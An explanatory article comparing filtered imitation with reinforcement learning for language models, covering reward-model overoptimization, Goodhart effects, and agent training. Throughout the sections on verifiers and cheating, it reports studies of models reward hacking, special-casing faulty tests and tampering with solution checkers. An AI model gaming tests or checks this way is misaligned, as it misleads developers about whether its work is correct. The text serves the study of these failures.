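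After learning that OpenAI had used a penalty of this kind for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, davidad felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much". He argued that a very small penalty doesn't protect the correlations and a very large one stops the model from learning. He also worried that gradient descent would concentrate the model on a few answers before the penalty had any effect. LawrenceC, another commenter, replied that a filter with a high threshold faces the same trade-off, and that developers who see this happen can raise the penalty.

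LawrenceC nevertheless found a case in which the two methods differ sharply. Suppose a model can write a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100. It can also write one adversarial sentence that the reward model mistakenly scores at 100,000. Filtering for rewards above 99 keeps about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, which then appears about once in 10,000 draws. If unpenalized reward maximization ever samples the adversarial sentence, it converges to producing that sentence every time.

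A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. To keep the adversarial sentence below half of all outputs, the penalty coefficient β must be at least about 7,200. At that strength, the best ordinary sentence becomes only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the model learns almost nothing. Capping the reward at 100 would help, because the adversarial sentence would then count as just another good sentence.

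Selection is safer here because it limits how much more likely any single answer can become. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely as before, so if the base model does something harmful once in a million answers, best-of-4 does it at most four times in a million. For a filter with pass rate p, the limit is 1/p. The tilt has no such limit unless the reward has a maximum. LawrenceC connected best-of-n to quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction q of the base model's answers. Jessica Taylor proved in 2015 that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score among policies that multiply expected harm by at most 1/q, whatever form the harm takes. Penalized reinforcement learning has a different guarantee, covering true rewards that are close enough to the measured one.

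None of this makes very strong filtering safe. LawrenceC noted that reinforcement learning often finds sentences that the base model would produce with probability below e⁻³⁰. Best-of-n would need about e³⁰, or 10 trillion, samples to search that far. Nobody would draw that many, and he didn't think the result would clearly be safe if someone did. Jenner suspected that filtering looks safe partly because people never filter hard enough to match a trained model's scores. If the answers raters like most are simple and false, both filtering and reinforcement learning will find them.

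The commenters call the two dangers causal and extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Causal Goodhart here means strengthening what produces the score without improving the quality that usually comes with it. Extremal Goodhart means the relation between score and quality fails at unusually high scores. davidad thought only the causal kind separated RLHF from filtering, and he wasn't very optimistic about filtering either. Rohin Shah expected the extremal kind to be worse for filtering, because filtering can raise the score only by picking increasingly extreme outputs.

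### Fine-tuning on the filtered answers

This defence applies to filtering at the time of use, when a program picks one of the model's answers and the model's parameters stay fixed. Filtered imitation also trains the model on the selected answers. That changes the parameters, which is the step davidad distrusted in reinforcement learning.

If the fit were exact, the defence would carry over, since the new policy would be the filtered distribution. In Marks's model, an inexact fit can lose the benefit. The filtered answers in the first row of the table have an average truth of 1.17 and a persuasiveness of 2. No setting of the three weights has an average truth above 1, and the only setting with a persuasiveness of 2 has a truth of zero. So fine-tuning on the filtered answers would lose some truth, some persuasiveness or both. A language model is far more flexible than a model with three weights,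 but it doesn't copy its training data exactly either.

The next round samples from this imperfect copy. If the copy has preserved persuasiveness better than truth, its persuasive answers are less true than the base model's, and the filter can't correct the loss because it measures only persuasiveness. These losses can build up from round to round, even if each round restarts training from the base model.

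Repetition also raises the limit on how much any single answer's probability can grow, from n times after one exact round of best-of-n to nᵏ times after k rounds. In LawrenceC's example, the adversarial sentence makes up 0.1% of outputs after five rounds of best-of-4, 6% after eight and 65% after ten.

The effect is weaker in real loops than in these figures, because a model with a one-in-a-million chance of writing the sentence will probably never write it in a few thousand samples. But a policy gradient would probably miss it too. In both cases, the model is protected because training doesn't find the error, and that protection shrinks as developers sample more.

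### Measuring overoptimization

The debate depended partly on an experiment that had appeared two months earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the "gold score", as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of them to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

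With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both curves, α is the initial gain from optimization, and β determines how soon the gain reverses. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the score would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain would be gone at d = 5, or 25 nats. The curve for reinforcement learning bends more slowly, because log d grows more slowly than d.

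Larger proxies had smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then confirmed it at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), so it is better supported than a curve fitted after the fact. The curve for reinforcement learning can't hold near d = 0, where it has an infinite slope.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a much higher divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with log n, while that of reinforcement learning without a penalty grew with about the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

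When Gao and colleagues instead compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, the results were similar. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score later peaked higher than best-of-n's. Shlegeris cited the similarity in the debate, though he thought it was little evidence about the long term. The result is evidence against the idea that selection is much safer than reinforcement learning at a given proxy score. It doesn't test filtered imitation, since best-of-n selects answers without training a model on them.

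A KL penalty also did less than the theory might suggest. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it affected quality much as stopping training earlier would. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both the gold score and the noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, the gold score rises on average by only half as much as the proxy score. This lowers α, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and so β, mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves the answers away from the text the proxy was trained on. For example, if all the long answers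 in its training data were good, the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

Under the same formula, developers can raise the final gold score by β · d · log k if they split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up, neither of which the researchers tested. The extra rounds help only because the reward model is retrained as the policy changes. RAFT used one reward model throughout, so it would not have this protection.

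In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, which use no reward model, with half the error of a quadratic. It used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a policy gradient or a separate score, since flaws in the preference data can be enough to cause it. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

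Selecting among a model's outputs can also do harm even without training on them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained proxy reward models on the preferences of a larger model and then applied best-of-n. As n increased, the true reward often rose and then fell, and in some cases it fell from the start. The decline was more visible when the preference labels were fewer or contained errors. A softened form of best-of-n, which doesn't always choose the top-scoring answer, reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level when tuned to suit the proxy.

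*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and held for both best-of-n and policies tilted toward reward. This fits the earlier finding that the quality of the score matters more than which of these two methods is used to optimize it.

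davidad pointed out that the gold model in all of these measurements stands for a rater's quick choice, which is itself a proxy for what a group of people would conclude after long thought. Gao and colleagues list the same limitation. An experiment whose gold score comes from another reward model can't show how far either method would exploit people's errors.

### Right answers by bad reasoning

A verifier checks only the result, so it makes different errors from a reward model. CommonsenseQA questions have five answer choices, so a verifier accepts about one random guess in five. It also accepts whatever reasoning came before the guess, as seen in STaR's rationales.

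Suppose a model reasons soundly on 10% of questions and guesses on the rest, with a one in five chance of guessing right. The accepted rationales are then 36% sound and 64% guesswork. If the model has memorized them, a second round on the same questions can't improve the mixture, because every accepted rationale ends in the right answer and will pass again. On new questions, most guesses fail, so if the model learns the habits behind its answers, exact rounds raise the sound share to 74% and then 93%. This may partly explain why crowdworkers tended to prefer STaR's later rationales.

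Training on selected outputs makes a bad habit more common when the habit passes the verifier more often than honest work does. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of questions in a way the verifier always accepts, while its honest attempts pass 60% of the time. If the model learns the distribution of accepted answers exactly, each round on new questions multiplies the odds of cheating by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

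| Rounds | Answers that cheat | Answers the verifier accepts | Answers that are honest and correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 60.4% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 64.6% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 62.6% | 85.0% | 22.5% |
| 15 | 95.6% | 98.2% | 2.7% |

When the score rewards cheating, the measured success rate rises in every round while the true rate falls. A policy gradient also pushes the model toward cheating, because cheating gets a higher reward than average. Filtering out wrong answers doesn't prevent this, because the filter uses the same score as the reward.

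Developers also can't find the problem by studying their training records, according to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier provides the rewards. If the verifier accepts an answer, training proceeds identically whether the answer is correct or a hack, so any probabilities and gradients a developer could log are also the same. No monitor that uses only these records can separate correct answers from hacks. The same reasoning applies to filtered imitation, which learns from the same verdicts, so developers using either method need some outside check of correctness.

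Checking the reasoning as well as the result helps only if that check is sound. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model had to explain decisions by citing the features that determined them. Training with an exact check of the explanation raised the model's score on new cases from 0.731 to 0.871 after 150 policy-gradient steps, averaged over two runs. With a weaker check, which tested only whether the cited features were sufficient for the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. Rewarding only the outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score drifted down to 0.714. The experiment used policy gradients, but a filter that applied the sufficiency check would also accept the padded explanations.

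Even a few accepted hacks can affect a model that learns by imitation. *Countdown-Code* is a test environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. It records separately whether the program accepted the answer and whether the mathematics is correct. Models learned to tamper during supervised fine-tuning when as little as 1% of the examples contained tampering. Discarding the answers that a detector flags also shapes what the model learns, because any hacks the detector misses stay in the training data.

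### Cheating after a clean filter

One experiment removed the detector's mistakes as far as possible and still produced a model that cheated more. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) used programming tasks with test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program fails that test. To pass every test, the model has to add a special case that returns the wrong value for that input. The researchers counted this as a hack.

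They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the tasks with instructions to pass the tests even if this required special cases. It hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers for each task and selected for honest ones. Another language model then screened for remaining hacks, and the researchers read many of the answers and removed two or three that the screening had missed. This left 146 honest solutions.

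They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions but left the instruction to hack out of the training prompts. On new tasks of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. A control model was trained on the same solutions with the original instruction in place, which is ordinary filtered imitation, and it hacked less often than before, as intended. The increase in hacking therefore came from changing the prompt between sampling and training.

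One possible explanation is in the reasoning before the final programs. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the accepted answers, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and recognized that one was wrong in 20%. In one answer, it was asked for a program that returns the largest of three numbers. It planned to return the first number in certain cases to match a faulty test, but then wrote a correct program. A filter that checks only the program accepts this answer, including the plan. Training on such answers with the instruction removed teaches the model to think about passing faulty tests without being asked.

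Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's text that shows no sign of it. They expected this to work mainly between copies of the same model, so they trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so the effect isn't purely subliminal. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have contributed.

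The researchers also trained a model only on hacks, with an instruction to hack. It hacked only slightly more than the model trained on honest solutions without the instruction. This is less alarming than it sounds because, as one reader objected, a model trained on hacks with an instruction to hack may learn to follow instructions and not to hack in general. The model trained on hacks without the instruction hacked the most.

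The set of 146 examples is small, and the effect appeared only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Training on the programs without the reasoning would test the researchers' explanation directly. They didn't do this, but they agreed with readers that someone should. They also wrote that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

The design closely resembles STaR's rationalization, which removes the hint between sampling and training. The model thus learns to reason without a hint the way it reasoned with one, and Singh and colleagues found many cases where that reasoning was faulty.

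## Tasks with many steps, and whether the result is an agent

In the experiments so far, the model mostly wrote one answer to one prompt. An agent takes a sequence of actions and sees a response after each one. A software agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches the code, edits a file and runs the tests, and each command returns output that the model didn't write. The state s is everything the agent has seen and done so far, an action a is its next command, and a run is the whole sequence up to the end of the task. A program often checks only the end result.

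Filtered imitation keeps the successful runs and trains the model to predict each action in them from the state before it.

### What imitation does at each step

If the model copies the kept runs exactly, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of an action:

π(a | s, success) = π(a | s) · P(success | s, a) / P(success | s).

P(success | s, a) is the chance that the run succeeds if the agent takes action a and then continues under its current policy. P(success | s) is the same chance averaged over the actions the agent might take. The update is the same as in reward-weighted regression, with success as the reward.

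Suppose a software agent starts by reproducing the bug in 20% of its runs, and 60% of those runs succeed. In the rest, it edits the code immediately, and 30% succeed. The overall success rate is 36%. If the agent is then trained for one round to match its successful runs exactly, it reproduces the bug first in 33% of its runs (0.2 × 0.6/0.36). This first step becomes more common, though nobody scored it separately, because it appears more often in successful runs than in runs overall.

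The chance of success after an action depends on how well the agent continues, so training can make a good action less common at first. Suppose an agent chooses equally often between restructuring the code and patching it. Patching succeeds 30% of the time. Restructuring always succeeds if the agent then takes the right next step and otherwise fails, and the agent initially takes that step only 10% of the time. The first round of training on successful runs cuts the share of restructuring from 50% to 25%. It also teaches the agent the right next step, because every successful run with restructuring contains that step. Restructuring then always succeeds, and its share rises to 53%, 79% and 93% over the next three rounds. An exact policy gradient would also lower the share of restructuring at first, because restructuring initially succeeds less often than patching.

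Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, study a related method on a fixed set of runs. The model learns to predict actions from the state and the run's return, which is its total reward, and at test time developers ask it for a high return. They prove that the method finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment is almost deterministic, the data contain enough runs with the requested return, and the requested return is the right one. The gap between the requested and the achieved return is at most

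ε · (1/α + 2) · H²,

where ε is the chance of an unexpected response at any step, α is the share of runs that reach the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If each step earns at most one point, a 50-step task has a maximum return of 50. With ε at 0.001 and α at 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 30 points, although the actual shortfall may be much smaller.

In one example, chance successes limit what a model learns by imitation. A policy picks a good action 10% of the time and a bad action otherwise. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. Each action supplies half of the successes, so a model that imitates them picks each action half the time. Its success rate is 50%, up from the policy's 18% but well short of the possible 90%. More data from the old policy wouldn't help, but new samples from the updated model do. With exact imitation, a second round raises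 the success rate to 82% and a third to 89%.

Imitating whole runs also makes poor use of partial successes. Reinforcement-learning methods based on dynamic programming estimate the value of each state from the states that follow it, so they can combine the good beginning of one run with the good end of another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data. In another of their examples, the environment is deterministic, but the model learns to prefer the better first action only from runs that occur less than once in 10^(H/2) attempts, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is less than once in ten billion attempts.

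### When a filter trains a gamble

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that always returns 6 or a gamble that returns 10 or 0 with equal chance. The gamble returns 5 on average, so the policy gradient trains the agent to choose the safe action. If developers instead train only on runs with a return above 7, they discard every safe run and every losing gamble, so the agent learns to gamble every time.

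The table shows the effect of other selection rules on an agent that starts by gambling half the time. Each of the middle rows describes one exact round.

| Rule | Share of gambles afterwards | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50% | 5.50 |
| Keep returns above 7 | 100% | 5.00 |
| Keep returns above 5 | 33% | 5.67 |
| Keep the best of 2 runs | 50% | 5.50 |
| Keep the best of 4 runs | 69% | 5.31 |
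| Weight each run by its return | 45% | 5.55 |
| Policy gradient, trained to the end | 0% | 6.00 |

Best-of-2 selection leaves the share of gambles unchanged, whatever that share was at the start, and best-of-n with n above 2 favours the gamble. Weighting runs by their return, as in reward-weighted regression, favours the safe action, which has the higher average return.

Researchers knew of this problem before language models. The cross-entropy method, a search procedure, repeatedly samples candidate solutions and shifts its sampling toward the top-scoring share. In *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013) showed that with noisy scores the procedure optimizes a quantile, a measure of how good the better outcomes are, rather than the average score. They also offer a variant that optimizes the average.

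Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give a gambling example with three actions. The first always returns 1. The second is a gamble that sometimes returns 1 but averages −2.5, and the third is a gamble that never returns exactly 1. A model trained to imitate the runs that returned 1 chooses the second action a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it has.

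Their remedy, ESPER, sorts runs into groups so that a run's group carries no information about its luck. It then labels each run with its group's average return and trains the model on these labels. In the gambling example, a group could contain all runs with the same action, so a lucky win would be labeled with the gamble's poor average return. ESPER reached the maximum average return of 1.0 on this task, while conditioning on the actual returns gave −0.02. On Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, ESPER scored 0.99 and conditioning on the actual returns scored 0.80, again out of 1.

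This disagreement between filtering and the policy gradient disappears when the score is right-or-wrong, because an action's average score is then its chance of success, the same quantity that raises its probability in the per-step formula. The disagreement can return when developers set a pass mark for a graded score. For example, *T²PO* (2026) prepares an agent for reinforcement learning by training it on the runs whose final score exceeds a threshold. Such a filter can favour gambles of this kind if the environment contains them.

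### Successes at the wrong task

The per-step formula also assumes that each kept run succeeded at the task the agent was attempting. Relabelling, which turns a failed run into a success at whatever it did achieve, breaks this assumption. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach and colleagues show that the resulting policy for a task is proportional to

β(a | s) · Q(s, a, task),

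where β is the average of the policies for all tasks, and Q measures how likely the action is to lead to the task's outcome. Their two-task example lost reward because β was worse than the policy the agent already had for each task, by more than the factor Q made up for.

They also tested a case with three actions and three tasks. Only action 1 solves the first task. Action 1 solves the third task 30% of the time and action 3 solves it 40% of the time, so the best policy for the third task always takes action 3. But the first task's policy settles on action 1, and averaging puts that action back into the third task's data in every round. After repeated rounds, the first task had its best policy, but the policies for the other two tasks were worse than at the start.

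To estimate β, their correction trains a second model to predict the action without being told the task. Dividing the relabelled policy by β leaves a number proportional to Q. The corrected method multiplies the task's own previous policy by this number, which removes the average from the update. For example, if an action makes up 50% of all the data and 80% of the data for one task, the correction multiplies its probability in that task's policy by 1.6, before rescaling. Their proof of convergence also requires discarding relabelled runs that the policy for the new task would have produced much more or less often, but they skip this step in their experiments.

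On an existing set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when the researchers skewed the distribution of actions in the data, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. Averaging does harm only where different tasks need different actions in the same states.

As with single answers, filtered imitation avoids the problem if each run stays with its own task. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that exact rounds converge to the best policy for an outcome if the agent pursues only that outcome in all its runs. Developers who reuse failed runs as examples for other tasks lose this guarantee.

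### Credit for single steps

A filter gives the same weight to every action in a successful run, including pointless commands and mistakes that the agent later repaired. GRPO also gives every token in a run the same advantage. Over enough runs the errors average out, because an action that makes no difference to success keeps its probability and a harmful one loses some. But this can take many runs. If 22% of runs succeed after one command and 18% after another, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,600 runs with each command.

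In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) used ten runs per task in each training iteration. They write that spreading a single reward over thousands of tokens makes updates noisy and inefficient, and they suggest three ways to assign credit more finely. Developers could reward intermediate progress (such as passing some of the tests), train a second model to estimate the value of each step, or start several runs from the same partial run so that differences in the results come from the later steps.

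A filter can also select individual steps. Golubev and colleagues kept only successful runs and excluded from them the actions that caused a formatting error. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the idea to failed runs. It examined 20 runs and judged that at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. It therefore has another language model mark each step as suitable for training or not, so that the agent can learn from the sound ones. *FailForge* (2026) describes mistakes as harder to locate in work on whole code repositories, because feedback is scarce and an early decision may cause trouble much later. It instead creates additional training material from tasks on which every attempt failed. How much step-level filtering helps therefore depends on whether a judge can recognize a bad step without seeing its consequences.

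Discarding failed runs can also leave an agent's tendency to get stuck in loops uncorrected. Developers often drop runs that exceed the model's maximum length, and Golubev and colleagues found that in their setting the agent was looping in many of these runs. Once they were excluded, training no longer discouraged looping, and it could become more frequent. They observed this during reinforcement learning, but a filter that keeps only successes also removes every run that ended in a loop.

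### Comparisons on software and web agents

The table shows two experiments in which the same model was trained with both filtered imitation and reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentage of test tasks the agent completed.

| Task | Model | Untrained agent | Filtered imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing reported bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 11.4 | 20.5 | 39.0 |
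| Using websites (WebArena-Lite) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8.5 | 23.0 | 44.8 |

The first row comes from Golubev and colleagues. They ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 programming tasks and kept the 6,548 runs whose code passed the tests, about 9% of the total. One pass of fine-tuning on these runs mainly taught the model to avoid its most common error, incorrectly formatted commands. They then trained this model further with DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier, for over 100 iterations.

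This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training rule, because the filtered model learned from one batch of runs, all from the untrained model, while reinforcement learning collected new runs in every iteration, more than 100,000 altogether. The last stage of reinforcement learning also doubled the length of text the agent could handle, but this explains little of the gap, since the agent had already reached 35.7% before the change. Golubev and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds of filtering with a similar number of runs, a test that would show how much of the remaining 15 points comes from fresh samples.

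The share of bugs that the agent fixed at least once in ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 43.0% with filtering and to 58.4% with reinforcement learning. Ten attempts are too few to show whether the agent learned anything its base model couldn't do, because Yue and colleagues' base models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match their trained versions.

The second row comes from *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), which first trained the model to copy 9,460 public demonstrations, raising its success rate to 20.6%, and then applied a multi-step version of GRPO on 647 training tasks. Filtered imitation reached 23.0%, only 2.4 points above copying the demonstrations, or four of the 165 test tasks. WebRL, an earlier method that gathers new runs but also trains on selected older ones, reached 42.4%, although it also used a separate reward model and training data from GPT-4. Much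 of the advantage over filtering therefore appears without strictly on-policy training. Some of the baseline figures may come from other papers, since Wei and colleagues reported the higher of the published result and their own reproduction.

Wei and colleagues give an example of how old runs can mislead a web agent. The agent's first task is to log out of an account and its second is to edit the account's profile, so it must log back in before editing. If an earlier version of the agent never managed to log out, none of its runs show this step, and a model trained on them has no chance to learn it. In tasks with many steps, changing one action changes the states in which later actions take place.

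Filtered imitation can do much better when a stronger model helps produce the runs. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses runs in which an expert model takes over from the model in training. The researchers kept the runs that passed all the tests and trained only on the expert's actions. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 4,961 such examples solved 40.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about the same as Golubev and colleagues' agent after reinforcement learning. The two agents started from different models, and one learned from an expert, so the result shows the value of better runs, not an advantage of the filter.

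Developers also combine filtered imitation with reinforcement learning. *T²PO* uses filtered imitation as a warm-up, because an untrained agent produces many malformed commands that disturb early reinforcement learning. The paper limits this stage to one pass over the data and reports that too much of it weakened the model's reasoning and made the later reinforcement learning less effective.

### Does selection produce goal pursuit?

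All these systems are agents in the sense that they act and respond to what happens. The dispute is about whether training leads a system to choose actions for their outcomes, including in situations it has never met. Before large language models, many people who worried about advanced AI expected it to be a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learns by maximizing reward. Some later took language models as evidence against this view, since a model can become highly capable by imitating human text. Filtered imitation resembles both approaches, because it uses the same loss function as imitation but trains on data selected for their results.

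One position is that selecting on outcomes restores the push toward goal pursuit. The per-step formula supports this, because imitating successful runs makes each action more likely in proportion to how often it leads to success. Eysenbach and colleagues prove a closely related result, that the distribution of future outcomes their method learns from is itself a Q-function, the quantity that many reinforcement-learning agents are trained to estimate and maximize. On this view, replacing the policy gradient with filtering changes the training procedure but still pushes the model toward pursuing goals. The gamble example limits this claim, because a filter with a pass mark and a policy gradient can favour opposite actions when the score is graded. If the trained behaviour amounts to pursuing a goal, the two procedures may then instil different goals.

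The opposite position is that training on one verdict per answer is too little to count as reinforcement learning, let alone to produce an agent. Samineni and colleagues defend the claim about the name with their bandit argument, which assumes that nothing outside the model responds while it writes and that every token receives equal credit. The first assumption fails when a website or a test suite responds to each action. Golubev and colleagues draw the same distinction, calling single-answer tasks a degenerate case in which the environment gives no feedback. The second assumption still holds for Golubev and colleagues' agent and for Wei and colleagues' agent, because each received one verdict per run. Samineni and colleagues tested their argument only on single-answer math problems, so their experiments provide no evidence about multi-step agents.

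A single verdict at the end of each run can also have large effects on behaviour over many steps. In the example of restructuring and patching, the agent learned both the right first move and the right follow-up from such verdicts within a few rounds. Learning this way is slow and noisy, but it isn't limited to the last step.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained systems don't pursue reward by default. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. A model rewarded for passing tests may come to pursue passing tests, tidy code or nothing in particular, and the update doesn't guarantee that it will pursue reward. The argument applies to both policy gradients and filtered imitation, because both can change a model that doesn't represent the reward. Return-conditioned models are different, because they receive the desired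 return as part of their input.

The reward-hacking experiment that Turner co-authored fits this account. The model cheated more after training on honest programs with the original instruction removed, so the selection rule didn't determine what the model learned. But the experiment involved single answers and a change of prompt, and it tested a habit of reasoning rather than a lasting goal.

Benchmark scores don't show which of these positions is right. An agent that completes 39% of its tasks may be pursuing success, or it may have learned a large set of useful routines. The mathematical results don't settle the question either, because they describe how often a policy takes each action in the states covered by training, and many different internal computations can produce the same probabilities.

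Golubev and colleagues write that a right-or-wrong reward encourages the agent to submit code "at any cost", even when it probably doesn't work. Giving up earns the same zero as a wrong submission, so the agent loses nothing by submitting. A filter creates the same incentive, because no run that gives up can pass it. But a simple habit would also lead the agent to submit too often.

A test would have to distinguish pursuing a goal from repeating a habit. Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, one by filtered imitation and one by policy gradient, until both succeed equally often. They could then block the usual route to success and see whether either agent finds another, or change the task so that the old routines no longer achieve the stated goal. Neither Golubev and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues ran such a test. Their filtered agents also succeeded much less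 often than the others, so a difference in persistence could reflect a difference in skill.
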